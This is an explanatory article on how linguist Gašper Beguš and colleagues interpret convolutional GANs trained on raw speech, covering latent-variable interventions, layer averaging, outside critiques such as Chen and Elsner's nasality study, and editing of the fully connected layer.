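# Gašper Beguš's methods for interpreting convolutional speech networks

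## What are these speech networks, and why would a linguist take them apart?

Gašper Beguš is a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, who trains neural networks on raw recordings and then works out what their internal parts encode. He is also the linguistics lead of Project CETI, which studies how sperm whales communicate. He came to this work from studying ancient languages such as Hittite and Sanskrit, as he recounts in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Hidden Whale Vowels*, a 2026 interview.

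A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure tunes these weights on examples. Beguš's networks take in random numbers and produce about one second of sound. After training, much of that sound resembles English syllables or words. The training examples are audio files without transcriptions, so no labels identify an [s] or distinguish consonants from vowels. If the output still contains a recognizable [s], something inside the network must be producing it. Finding out what produces it, and where, is a problem of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally.

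Beguš was first interested in how children acquire the sounds of a language. In *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020), he points out that most computational models of this process start from phonemes, the discrete sound units that distinguish one word from another, as if the child already had them. An infant has only sound, as does a network trained on raw audio. In much of the paper, he tries to answer other researchers' objection that neural networks make poor theories of language because nobody can see what they have learned. In OpenAI's *Understanding Animals* (2026), a recorded talk, he justifies interpretability more broadly, saying that science looks for causal explanations and that interpretability can add them to the strong performance of modern models.

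### Two networks trained against each other

The basic design is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It has two parts. The generator turns random numbers into an output, in this case a sound. The discriminator scores both real recordings and generated sounds for realism. Training adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between the two sets of scores, and adjusts the generator so that its sounds score higher.

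The generator never receives a recording and learns about speech only through the discriminator's score. The training procedure calculates how the score of a generated sound would change if the generator's weights changed slightly, then shifts the weights in the direction that raises it. An autoencoder, a common alternative, is instead trained to reproduce each input closely. Beguš prefers the GAN partly because its outputs are not copies, so a sound combination that no recording contains is evidence of what the network has generalized. For example, one of his networks, whose training words included *suit* and *dark*, produced *start*, although none of its training recordings contained [st].

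For audio he uses WaveGAN, which Donahue, McAuley and Puckette presented in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018) as an adaptation of an image generator. With G for the generator, D for the discriminator, x for a recording and z for the random input, the training objective is

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

The first term is the average score of the recordings, and the second is that of the generated sounds. Training adjusts the discriminator D to widen the gap between these averages and the generator G to narrow it. A penalty keeps the score from changing too steeply as the sound changes. Under that restriction, the widest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The discriminator gets five updates for each generator update so that its estimate of the distance stays reasonably good.

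The sound quality is modest. When Donahue and colleagues trained WaveGAN on the spoken digits zero to nine, human listeners and an automatic classifier agreed on the digit in 58 percent of the best model's outputs. Listeners labeled 95 percent of real recordings correctly, and guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

### From 100 numbers to one second of sound

The generator's input is a list of 100 numbers, the latent variables. During training each one takes a random value between −1 and 1, the training range. The first layer, the fully connected layer, expands these 100 numbers into 16,384. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, describe the step as a weighted sum of 100 patterns:

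$$h = b + z_1W_1 + z_2W_2 + \dots + z_{100}W_{100}$$

Each W is a set of 16,384 weights belonging to one latent variable, and b is a constant. Doubling a latent variable therefore doubles its contribution at this point. No other layer has weights that belong to a single latent variable.

The network then rearranges the 16,384 values into 1,024 short series of 16 time points each. From here on it trades the number of series for detail in time:

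| Stage | Number of series | Time points in each | Time per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 1,024 | 16 | 64 ms |
| First convolutional layer | 512 | 64 | 16 ms |
| Second convolutional layer | 256 | 256 | 4 ms |
| Third convolutional layer | 128 | 1,024 | 1 ms |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 64 | 4,096 | 0.25 ms |
| Output | 1 | 16,384 | 0.0625 ms |

The output is a waveform of 16,384 values, which at 16,000 values per second lasts 1.024 seconds. (That the first and last stages both hold 16,384 values is a coincidence of the design.)

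A transposed convolution connects each stage to the next. It inserts zeros between the existing time points to make four times as many, then slides learned filters, each 25 points long, along the result. The series of values that one filter produces over time is a feature map. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, follows every convolutional layer except the last. The last layer instead squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, which suits a sound wave.

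The trained generator contains no further randomness, so the same 100 numbers always give the same waveform. An experimenter can therefore hold 99 latent variables fixed and change the remaining one, and any difference in the sound must come from that change.

The architecture inserts zeros, which creates spurious tones. Donahue and colleagues sent single pulses through 1,000 untrained generators with random weights and found sharp peaks at multiples of 250, 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, the rates at which the inner layers run. Anyone looking for pitch inside such a network has to account for these tones, which come from the architecture and are unrelated to speech.

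### A third network that recovers a code

The training objective of plain WaveGAN doesn't favor a generator in which one latent variable controls one property of the sound. In *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, Beguš (2020) adds a third network to encourage this, an idea borrowed from the image model InfoGAN. He sets aside a few latent variables as a latent code. The third network, called the Q-network, receives only the generated sound and is trained to infer the code that went into the generator. It has the same structure as the discriminator except for the final layer.

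The two versions differ in the form of the code. In ciwGAN the code is one-hot, so one variable is 1 and the others are 0. Four words need the codes (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. In fiwGAN the code is binary, so the same four words need only two variables, with the codes (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and n variables give 2ⁿ codes. The binary form appeals to phonologists because a single variable can represent a feature that several words share. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) later trained a fiwGAN on sperm whale clicks in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*. In both versions the rest of the input is random, so a ciwGAN for five words has 5 code variables and 95 random ones.

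Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, write the full objective for ciwGAN with one extra term:

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c,z}[\log Q(G(z,c))]$$

Here c is the code, the logarithm is of the probability that the Q-network assigns to the correct code, and λ sets the term's weight. The term is smallest when that probability is 1. Because the objective is minimized over both Q and G, training also pushes the generator toward sounds from which the code is easy to recover. The formula in Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš is instead a loss from Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method unrelated to the Q-network, but their description in words agrees with the objective above.

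The extra term encourages the generator to tie codes to words. Suppose the training set holds hundreds of recordings of each of five words, from many speakers. The discriminator's score already pushes every output toward sounding like one of the five. The extra term rewards the generator for producing five groups of outputs that a network can tell apart by sound, and grouping them by word is an easy way to do that. Beguš grants that the generator could in principle attach the code to any acoustic property, but argues that most alternatives would make the code harder to recover.

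I take this to be the weakest link in the design, if a necessary one.

This argument is about what is easiest, so it doesn't guarantee the outcome. In the OpenAI talk, Beguš reports an exception. Some of his models produced odd silences that made no sense until he looked inside the models and found that the silences carried information. On its web page, *Building artificial baby language learners*, his lab credits the models with "communicative intent". Mechanically, that phrase refers to the extra term in the objective.

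After training, the generator and the Q-network can be used separately. *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously* (2022) treats the generator as a model of speaking and the Q-network as a model of recognizing words, even though the Q-network received no real recordings during training.

### The sounds in question

The experiments measure a handful of acoustic properties, and the word *spit* has most of them. It opens with frication, the hiss of air through a narrow gap, which has no regular period. Then the lips close for the [p], and there is a short silence. During the vowel, the vocal folds vibrate, and listeners hear the rate of vibration, called the fundamental frequency or F0, as pitch. The mouth and throat strengthen some frequencies in that vibration more than others. These resonances, called formants, distinguish vowels. The lowest two are close together in "ah"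 and far apart in "ee". The intensity envelope is the slow rise and fall of loudness across the word.

English speakers also release the [p] in *pit* with a puff of air, called aspiration, which nearly disappears when an [s] comes first. Phoneticians measure aspiration as the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of vocal fold vibration. In the recordings Beguš used for his first experiment, this delay averaged 49.6 milliseconds after a word-initial /p/ and 19.4 milliseconds when an [s] preceded the /p/. To learn this rule, a network has to connect two stretches of sound separated by silence.

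### Speech as a test case

Most work on interpreting convolutional networks deals with images. In slides for a conference talk on their paper, Beguš and Zhou (2023) call spoken language "an ideal testing ground". Their main reason is that a long tradition of work in phonetics and phonology has established which units people use to divide up continuous sound. A researcher examining a speech network therefore knows what a sensible interpretation might look like.

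Speech also offers patterns of varying difficulty. The aspiration rule is computationally simple. Reduplication, which many languages use, is much harder. A speaker copies part of a word, so that *para* becomes *papara* and *tara* becomes *tatara*. The prefix has one function but no fixed form, so a learner has to learn to copy. Reduplication ranks well above most other sound patterns on the Chomsky hierarchy, which orders patterns by the computing power they require. *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) uses reduplication as the harder test for the same kind of network.

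Linguists also take these networks apart to compare them with people. Children learning English at first put too much aspiration into words like *spit*, and Beguš's network sometimes made the same error. The signals inside a network also change over time, so researchers can compare them with electrical recordings from the brain.

Beguš and Zhou quote earlier work by Muckenhirn and colleagues, who argued that plots of a speech network's activity over time give little insight because they lack the visual cues that images provide. The claim that speech is easier to interpret than vision therefore needs support from the methods' results.

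The networks are also small. Donahue and colleagues list layer sizes that add up to about 19 million weights for the generator, a tiny fraction of the number in a current language model. *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (2025) reports training sessions of about five hours on a single graphics processor. The first aspiration experiment used 5,463 clips, the five-word ciwGAN used 3,205, and the reduplication experiment used 996.

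When Donahue and colleagues trained WaveGAN on TIMIT, a corpus of sentences read by 630 American speakers, they got "speech-like babbling", which Beguš considered useless for phonological analysis. He instead used only the beginnings of words like *pit* and *spit*. He defends this choice as experimental control, because with the full vocabulary in the data, the length of aspiration might depend on something other than the [s]. The defense is fair, but the resulting training set has just two kinds of sequence, and 90 percent of the clips have no [s]. This leaves open how a network would encode [s] amid the rest of English.

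These papers' description of the training as "unsupervised" also needs some qualification, because Beguš names two supervised aspects of ciwGAN and fiwGAN. People cut the words out of continuous speech beforehand, and the models do best when the number of available codes matches the number of words, though he found signs of word learning even with a large mismatch.

Beguš and Zhou also tried something bigger, a WaveGAN with nine intermediate layers trained on 559,992 recordings of 508 words from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks. They stopped training after 34,577 steps, when the model showed mode collapse, a common failure of GANs in which the outputs lose their variety.

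## How does pushing one input variable past its training range show what it encodes?

The first network Beguš analyzed was the plain WaveGAN trained on the beginnings of words like *pit* and *spit*. Of its 5,463 training clips, 533 began with [s]. The network had no latent code to tie particular latent variables to particular sounds.

Beguš stopped training after 12,255 steps, when the outputs had become clear enough to measure. By then the generator had learned the aspiration rule, but imperfectly. Its aspiration was on average 22.5 milliseconds shorter after [s] than without it, compared with 32.4 milliseconds shorter in the recordings. In 19 of 156 outputs with [s], the aspiration lasted longer than in any recording with [s]. Beguš then looked for the latent variables responsible for the [s].

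### From labels to interventions

Beguš generated 3,800 outputs from random inputs, labeled each by hand for [s], and found it in 271 (7.13 percent). He then fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how strongly each of the 100 latent variables raises or lowers the probability of an [s]. Some of the six versions allowed for curved relationships, but most relationships were close to linear, and all six versions ranked the variables similarly. Seven variables stood out: z5, z11, z14, z26, z29, z49 and z74. The estimates drop steeply after the seventh, though Beguš calls the cutoff "somewhat arbitrary". Also, 271 positive cases are few for 100 predictors.

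The regression estimate for z11 reflects the variable's average effect on the amount of [s] within the training range, whereas regressions usually show only an association. The latent variables are random, independent of one another and the generator's only input, so no hidden cause could raise both z11 and the amount of [s]. Interventions check the effect on new outputs and can go beyond the training range.

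Beguš first tested values within the training range. He set each of the seven variables to 1 or −1, whichever favored [s], and left the other 93 random. Of 100 outputs, 73 contained an [s] or a similar sound.

Setting z11 alone to −1 only modestly raised the share of outputs with [s], as Beguš and Zhou note. At −15, 87 of 100 outputs had an [s], and 96 did at −25. Beguš and Zhou explain that later work used 15 because larger values no longer changed the output substantially.

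Beguš next tested whether the regression had ranked the variables correctly. He took the 25 variables with the highest estimates and six more from further down the list, and set each in turn to 4.5 or −4.5. He used the same 100 random settings of the other variables for each, which gave 3,100 outputs to label. Variables with higher estimates did produce more [s], and several lower-ranked ones produced it at close to the ordinary rate of 7 percent. So estimates from inside the training range generally predicted what happened outside it. The match was not perfect. For example, z14 produced a noise between [s] and strong aspiration, which Beguš found difficult to classify.

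Finally, he interpolated each of the seven variables from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5 while holding the other 99 fixed. As z11 rose, the hiss of the [s] grew fainter and then vanished, leaving a syllable like the start of *pit*. Aspiration often appeared where the hiss had been. (Beguš and Zhou later followed this change through the inner layers.) To rule out a general loss of volume, Beguš compared the intensity of the hiss with that of the following vowel. The hiss faded relative to the vowel for all seven variables except z74. In this respect, z11 adjusts the loudness of the hiss more than it simply turns it on or off.

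### Why large values work

The explanation starts in the fully connected layer, which adds up 100 weight matrices, each multiplied by its latent variable.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that all 100 matrices have size 1 and are uncorrelated. A variable drawn evenly from −1 to 1 has a typical size of 1/√3, or about 0.58. Uncorrelated contributions partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. For the 99 variables other than z11 it is

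$$\sqrt{\frac{99}{3}} \approx 5.7$$

When z11 is set to 1, its contribution to the next layer is 0.17 times as large as that of the other variables. The ratio rises to 0.78 at 4.5, 2.6 at 15, and 4.4 at 25. At 25, z11 largely determines what the next layer receives, whatever values the other variables have.

In real networks, the weights differ in size between input variables. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš found larger weights for the code variables of a ciwGAN than for its random ones. The output also depends on more than size. In the same calculation, the combined contribution of seven variables at the edge of the training range is only 0.48 times that of the rest, yet they produced [s] in 73 of 100 outputs. Presumably all seven push the output toward [s], while the other variables' contributions to that sound mostly cancel out.

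A very large variable still dominates in the later layers. Doubling a ReLU's inputs doubles its outputs, and convolutions behave the same way, apart from added constants that matter less as the values grow. Once z11 dominates, moving it further from zero should therefore give much the same sound, only louder, until the amplitude reaches the last layer's limit of 1. This fits Beguš's finding that with z11 at −25, the hiss reached the maximum amplitude in all 100 outputs.

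### Copying a syllable

*Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* applies the technique to reduplication. Beguš trained a ciwGAN on 996 recordings of invented words by one speaker, some bare, like *pala*, and some reduplicated, like *papala*. He never paired the two forms. During training the latent code was always either [1, 0] or [0, 1]. He then generated 100 outputs for each of four settings:

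| Latent code | Bare | Reduplicated |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 78 | 22 |
| [0, 1] | 40 | 60 |
| [5, 0] | 98 | 2 |
| [0, 5] | 13 | 87 |

The two middle rows show that within the training range, the code [0, 1] still produced a bare word 40 percent of the time. The near-categorical split appears only at 5, so it shows the direction of each code variable's effect but exaggerates how consistently the code determines the output.

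A network could produce this table without connecting *pala* to *papala*. One code might select from the bare words and the other from the reduplicated ones. To test this, Beguš moved the code from [1.5, 0] through [0, 0] to [0, 1.5] in small steps while keeping the other 98 variables fixed, and repeated this for 100 settings of those variables. In 55 cases the output stayed bare or reduplicated throughout. In the other 45 it changed from bare to reduplicated, and in about 25 of these the result was the bare word's own reduplicated form, as when *piru* became *papiru*. In the remaining 20, other sounds changed too, as when *tiju* became *dadaji*.

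According to the abstract, the change happens with no other substantial differences "in the majority of cases". That is true of 25 of the 45 outputs that changed (56 percent), but those 25 are only a quarter of all 100 outputs. This is still far more than chance would give, because the training data held 243 different reduplicated forms and random pairing would rarely produce the right one.

The hardest test used words beginning with [s], which appeared in the training set only as 132 recordings of unreduplicated words. Beguš used regression to find z90, a variable linked to [s], then set it to 7 and the code to [0, 7.25]. About 33 of 100 outputs were reduplicated words with [s], like *sasiru*. The rest were reduplicated words with other consonants or unreduplicated words with [s]. No output had a prefix that clearly mismatched its word, like *pasiru*. A network that had only learned to attach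 *pa* or *ta* as optional pieces should produce such mismatches, so their absence is good evidence for copying. However, Beguš labeled all these outputs himself, and the 33 percent rate comes from settings far outside the training range.

Beguš repeated the experiment with a plain WaveGAN, which has no Q-network. The WaveGAN produced reduplicated [s]-words in only 1 of 100 outputs at one setting and 4 of 100 at another. This suggests that the Q-network helps, although the comparison used one trained network of each kind.

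In the plain WaveGAN, a single variable stood out for [s], whereas the network trained on 630 speakers used at least seven. *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations in speech* (Beguš 2020) reports a similar case, in which one variable controlled whether invented words had a prefix. Beguš suggests that less varied recordings lead to sharper encoding, which would mean that the clearest results come from the data least like ordinary speech.

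### Learned in training, or produced by the push?

Extreme values can be misleading, as two variables in the first experiment show. At 4.5 or −4.5, z41 and z98 gave a high proportion of outputs with [s], although they ranked well below the top seven in the regression. When Beguš moved them back toward zero, the [s] disappeared at values inside the training range, so these variables probably weren't used to produce [s] during training. He suggests that the [s] at extreme values may be a side effect of some other property that the variables control.

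For this reason he kept only variables that affected [s] both inside and outside the training range. The regression is essential because someone who tried only extreme values would have added z41 and z98 to the list. Beguš says only a handful of variables affect [s] in both ranges. But he tested 31 of the 100, most of them chosen for their high estimates, so there could be more among the other 69.

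The same doubt applies to Beguš's finer conclusion about the seven variables, that together they control whether an [s] is present and individually they probably control different properties of its sound. He measured the spectrum of the hiss, meaning how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies, at each variable's extreme value, usually 4.5 or −4.5, and at the last value before the [s] disappeared. The variables generally gave the same kind of hiss just before the [s] disappeared, but there were clear differences at the extreme value. For example, the average frequency of the hiss changed differently over time with z11 than with most of the others.

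This reading has some merit. Training fixed each variable's weight matrix, but at ordinary values the contributions of the other 99 variables hide its individual pattern. The hiss is also faint just before it vanishes, so differences are hard to measure there.

But the later layers never received such large and lopsided inputs during training, and the discriminator never scored the resulting sounds. Seven different matrices could easily produce seven different distortions when multiplied by 4.5, even if their differences don't affect ordinary outputs. The measurements support the modest claim that the seven matrices differ in ways that can affect the hiss. Showing that each has its own function would require finding the same differences within the training range, for instance by setting each variable to 1 and −1 and averaging over many random inputs.

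### Nasal vowels in English and French

Beguš and Zhou describe the result of the first experiment as "an almost one-to-one mapping" between single latent variables and [s] in the output. Chen and Elsner (2023) ran the most direct outside test of that claim in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*. They studied nasality, which arises when air flows through the nose. In English, a vowel becomes nasal before a nasal consonant, as in *ban*, so its nasality is predictable. In French, vowel nasality alone can distinguish words, such as *pote* and *ponte*. A network trained on French should therefore need to control vowel nasality separately from nasal consonants, while one trained on English should not.

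Chen and Elsner trained one ciwGAN on 8,729 English clips and another on 4,686 French ones. Each clip consisted of a vowel and the consonant after it. They followed Beguš's procedure of regression and intervention, but used a neural network classifier to label the outputs. They varied the selected variables between −5 and 5, first one at a time, then in pairs.

To test whether the frequency of each syllable type mattered, they also trained two more networks on artificially balanced data. The English set had 5,570 clips of vowels before stops and 5,570 of vowels before nasal consonants. The French set used a single vowel and had 1,031 clips of each of four types. The original French data had only 47 clips of a nasal vowel before a nasal consonant, and the paper doesn't explain where the additional clips came from.

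The table lists the variables that controlled each property. The numbering is specific to each network, so z60 in one network is unrelated to z60 in another.

| Training data | Nasal consonant | Nasal vowel |
|---|---|---|
| English | mainly z90, also z13 | none found |
| French | mainly z4, with some interaction with z37 | z88 and z91 together |
| English, balanced | z60 and z68 together | z60 and z71 together |
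| French, balanced | z60 and z71 together | z16 and z88 together |

In the English network, seven variables correlated with nasal vowels, but changing their values produced no regular change in the vowel. The two with the strongest correlation mainly affected the consonant, and nasal vowels appeared only alongside nasal consonants. The French network had separate variables for nasal vowels and nasal consonants. It tended to produce nasal vowels when z88 was positive and z91 was negative, so neither variable was enough by itself.

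Balancing the data made the English and French networks more alike. In the balanced English network, z60 was entangled, affecting both vowels and consonants. Nasal consonants appeared unless z60 and z68 were both negative, and nasal vowels appeared when neither z60 nor z71 was negative. This network also produced a few nasal vowels before stops, as French does. In the balanced French network, no variable controlled nasal vowels alone, and the settings that produced them also produced nasal consonants.

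Chen and Elsner conclude that single variables matched identifiable features in the original English experiment but not in the other three. They take this as evidence that the network does not have an independent dimension for every phonological feature. But they agree with Beguš's broader claim that GANs are good phonological learners, because the networks treated nasality differently in the two languages, much as linguists would expect.

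Several limitations weaken Chen and Elsner's evidence against Beguš. In the illustration above, a variable set to 5 contributes only 0.87 times as much as all the others together, so it is unsurprising that a second variable still has an effect. Chen and Elsner didn't try 15 or 25. Their classifier for English nasal vowels was also makeshift. TIMIT doesn't label these vowels, so they combined a vowel detector with a nasality detector trained on consonants. They also trained only one network per condition. Beguš and Zhou note that the variables linked to a given sound differ between training runs, so some of the differences between languages could be differences between runs.

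"One-to-one" was too strong even for Beguš's own experiment, where at least seven variables influenced [s]. His result with z11 shows that one variable, pushed far enough, can force a sound to appear, but not that the sound depends on only one variable in ordinary use. Chen and Elsner's results make that less likely as a general rule.

Chen and Elsner found pairs of variables that jointly control a single property, and Beguš doesn't appear to have published a reply. He had already argued in 2020 that rule-like patterns come from variables acting together, but he meant variables for different properties, such as a prefix and a change in the consonant after it.

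Later papers cite their result differently. In *Deciphering Assamese Vowel Harmony with Featural InfoWaveGAN*, Barman, Mahanta and Sharma (2024) cite it as confirmation that latent variables correspond to identifiable phonological features, but they omit the result's main qualification. *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* is closer to the original, describing two variables that predictably change how nasal a vowel is when they are adjusted together.

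## What do the layers between the input and the sound encode?

Setting z11 to −15 gives most outputs an [s], but this doesn't show how the generator turns that number into the sound. Beguš and Zhou developed a way to find where loudness, pitch and individual speech sounds become visible in the four convolutional layers before the output.

### Reading a layer as a sound

Single feature maps are hard to read. Beguš and Zhou found that the same map could respond to different properties in different outputs, even when those outputs were similar. They therefore average all the maps in a layer at each point in time:

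$$t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

Here Cᵢ is the i-th feature map after the ReLU, n is the number of maps in the layer, and t is the resulting series. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so activity in one map can't cancel activity in another.

The series covers the same 1.024 seconds as the output. Beguš and Zhou cap its values at 1, fill the gaps between time points with straight lines to reach 16,000 values per second, and save the result as an audio file. Praat, a program that phoneticians use to analyze recordings, can then measure pitch or loudness in a layer much as it would in a person's voice.

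In the network trained on the beginnings of words like *pit* and *spit*, the average of layer 4 looks a lot like the final sound, with noise for the [s], silence for the [p], and a regular vibration for the vowel. Across 25 random outputs, vowel durations measured in layer 4 explained 97 percent of the variation in the final durations. So for this layer at least, plots over time are more informative than Muckenhirn and colleagues had suggested. In layer 3, the noise, silence, and vibration are no longer clearly distinct.

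The architecture helps explain the match in duration. Only one set of filters separates layer 4 from the output, and each filter spans 25 samples of the final sound, or about 1.6 milliseconds, so this last step can barely move the start or end of a vowel.

Averaging also allows a comparison with the brain, because electrodes on the scalp pick up the summed activity of many cells. In 2023 Beguš and two co-authors used recordings from an earlier experiment, in which 14 English and 15 Spanish speakers heard a syllable that sounds like *ba* to the English speakers and *pa* to the Spanish speakers. They fed the same syllable to four discriminators, two trained on English and two on Spanish, and averaged the layer nearest the sound. After they rescaled this average and aligned it in time, it correlated with the brainstem response at 0.74 for English and 0.77 for Spanish. Both signals follow the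 vibration of the same vowel, so some similarity is expected. The more specific similarity is in timing, since one early peak came 0.9 milliseconds later in the Spanish speakers and several peaks came about 0.5 milliseconds later in the Spanish-trained discriminators. But when they also tested the discriminators with generated syllables, one of the two significant differences was in the opposite direction.

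### Loudness first, pitch later?

To compare the layers, Beguš and Zhou generated 30 outputs from the ciwGAN trained on reduplication. They marked the 38 stretches of regular vibration by hand, then measured intensity and F0 in the final sound and in the average of each layer. They also measured F0 in 25 outputs of the deeper WaveGAN, which has nine intermediate layers. The table gives the correlations between each layer and the final sound, starting with the layer nearest the sound.

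| Network and property | Nearest layer | Second nearest | Third nearest | Fourth nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ciwGAN (layers 4 to 1), intensity | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| ciwGAN (layers 4 to 1), F0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Deeper WaveGAN (layers 9 to 6), F0 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The plain WaveGAN gave similar figures for layer 4, with 0.62 for intensity and 0.53 for F0. Beguš and Zhou conclude that the generator forms the intensity envelope in the earliest layers, then gradually adds pitch and formants.

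The number of points in each layer partly forces this order. A series of values can represent a vibration only if it has at least two points per cycle. Layer 2 of the ciwGAN has 256 points in 1.024 seconds, or 250 per second, so the highest frequency it can carry directly is 125 Hz. (The paper rounds this to 128.) The limits for layers 1, 3 and 4 are about 31, 500 and 2,000 Hz. Loudness changes slowly enough to fit into layer 1. The pitch of an ordinary voice is too high for that layer, however the network is trained, and the pitch of many voices is too high even for layer 2.

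Beguš and Zhou consider whether the network could have gotten around this limit by storing F0 at a fraction of its real value, such as half. Such scaling doesn't affect a correlation, so the correlation should still have been high. Since it was close to zero in layers 1 and 2, they infer that the network didn't do this.

The reply rules out less than it seems to. Their plot of F0 in this network covers only 250 to 325 Hz, so most of the values probably fell in that range. Half of F0 would then be 125 to 163 Hz, which is still too high for layer 2, so the network would have needed a third of F0 or less.

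An early layer can encode pitch without vibrating at that pitch. The generator computes everything after layer 1 from layer 1 alone, so if two outputs differ in pitch, their first layers must differ too, perhaps in which of the 512 maps are active. Beguš and Zhou allow for such an abstract code, but their method can't detect it. The low correlations show only that pitch is missing from the average as a vibration.

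The deeper WaveGAN offers better evidence that pitch emerges in the later layers. Beguš and Zhou match its layers 6 and 7 to layer 3 of the smaller network, which can represent frequencies up to 500 Hz. If layers 6 and 7 have as many time points as that layer, they could have represented the pitch of most voices directly, but the correlations there were only 0.15 and 0.25.

A layer of the Q-network can encode a contrast without reproducing its waveform. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers in unsupervised acoustic word classification*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) trained a ciwGAN on eight words and gave its Q-network 1,067 held-out recordings. In the Q-network's layer 1, which is nearest the sound, the [s] of *ask* and the "sh" of *wash* produced averages with different shapes over time. By layer 4 the shapes no longer differed significantly, but the overall level of activity did.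 Whole words still had distinct shapes in layer 5, where *ask* differed from all seven others. In a fiwGAN trained on all 6,229 words of TIMIT, *ask* and *wash* differed mainly in a narrow stretch that probably corresponds to the [s] or "sh". The generator could also encode contrasts by level, though nobody appears to have tested this for pitch.

Formants gave the poorest results. Between layer 4 of the ciwGAN and the final sound, the correlation was 0.40 for the second formant and −0.38 for the first. The second formant sometimes exceeds the layer's 2,000 Hz limit, but the first normally lies well below it, so the limit doesn't explain the negative correlation. Beguš and Zhou note that formants are difficult to measure even in clean human recordings. They still describe layer 4 as having a clear formant structure, but its formants often differ from those of the final sound.

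All these correlations come from small samples, and Beguš and Zhou pooled the measurements from different outputs. The 40 pitch values from one vowel are not 40 independent observations. With pooled measurements, a correlation of 0.5 could also arise either because a layer follows the rise and fall of pitch within a word or merely because it separates high-pitched outputs from low-pitched ones.

There is also no untrained network for comparison. Each convolutional filter works on a short stretch of time, so a burst of activity in layer 1 tends to produce a loud stretch at the same place in the output even with random weights. Some of the correlation for intensity may therefore not result from learning.

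### From one number to a hiss

Beguš and Zhou also combined averaging with interpolation. They moved z11 between 5 and −15 in steps of 2 and plotted the average of every layer at each step.

In layer 1, only four of the 64 time points rose into spikes as z11 fell. In layer 2, the spikes became a more detailed outline of the coming hiss. Layer 3 had a noise-like stretch that grew relative to the vowel. In layer 4, the noise, silence and vowel were separate, as in the final sound. Other settings of the remaining 99 variables gave similar results.

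Some of this follows from arithmetic, since a more extreme value of z11 will generally raise activity further wherever z11 already raises it in layer 1. The location of the increase is more informative, because z11 acted on four points, whereas a variable that affected the whole second of sound would have raised activity across the layer.

Reduplication showed up less clearly. As Beguš and Zhou raised the second code variable from 0 to 2, a few spikes appeared in layer 1 for the original vowel and the copied one, but they stood out less than the spikes for [s]. The later layers showed two vowels with a consonant between them. In the example they plotted, a word like *daji* first gained a copied syllable beginning with [d]. Both [d]s then changed to [t], so the consonants still matched, as they should if the network is copying.

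If one map becomes active just as another becomes inactive, the average across maps can stay flat and hide both changes, even though the next layer weights each map separately and can distinguish them. To check for this, Beguš and Zhou generated 1,000 outputs, half with z11 at −15 and half at 15. They averaged each of layer 4's 64 maps over all the outputs, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the maps into two groups by the shape of their activity.

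Maps in one group had a single spike near the start, where the [s] occurs, and little activity afterwards. Maps in the other group had the same spike and more spikes during the rest of the syllable. In an example without [s], the first group was only weakly active. Beguš and Zhou interpret the first group as encoding [s] almost exclusively and the second as encoding both [s] and what follows.

This is evidence that the maps specialize to some degree, but there are two groups because Beguš and Zhou set the algorithm to produce two. The outputs also came from extreme values, at which the hiss is unusually loud. Beguš and Zhou plotted some individual maps during the interpolation and saw much the same progression as in the averages. But they had chosen the maps whose activity varied least as z11 changed, so these maps may not be typical.

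All of these interventions change the input. z11 can affect the sound only through layer 1, but the four visible spikes might not be the part of layer 1 that produces the [s]. Testing whether they are would require changing the spikes directly and leaving the rest of the layer unchanged.

### Editing the fully connected layer

Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš made this more direct kind of change in the fully connected layer rather than in layer 1. They trained a ciwGAN on 5,803 recordings of nine words, with one code variable for each word. The paper is inconsistent about which nine words these were. They then fed the weight matrix of a single code variable straight into the convolutional layers, leaving out the other 99 matrices and the constant that the fully connected layer normally adds.

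Each of the nine matrices produced its own recognizable word. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš also tried the nine matrices of the random variables with the largest weights, but these did not. Feeding in a variable's matrix alone isolates its effect, much as setting the variable to 25 does, but it removes the other variables instead of outweighing them. The word therefore doesn't depend on an oversized input, although the convolutional layers never received a matrix on its own during training.

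A matrix has 1,024 rows, called channels, and 16 columns, each covering 64 milliseconds. Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš fed in single columns and found 12 that produced only a vowel, one for every vowel in the nine words. Columns for vowels like "ee" generally correlated positively with one another, even when they came from different words, and negatively with columns for vowels like "ah". The second vowel of *carry* was an exception, but it also sounded less like the other "ee" vowels.

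The training objective doesn't require this similarity. It rewards the generator for making words easy to tell apart, which could even favor storing each word differently. Because all the columns pass through the same convolutional layers, those that produce similar sounds might resemble each other anyway, but they wouldn't have to, since with 1,024 channels many different columns could probably produce the same vowel. The result is good evidence that the network reuses its way of storing vowels, at least for the broad difference between "ee" and "ah".

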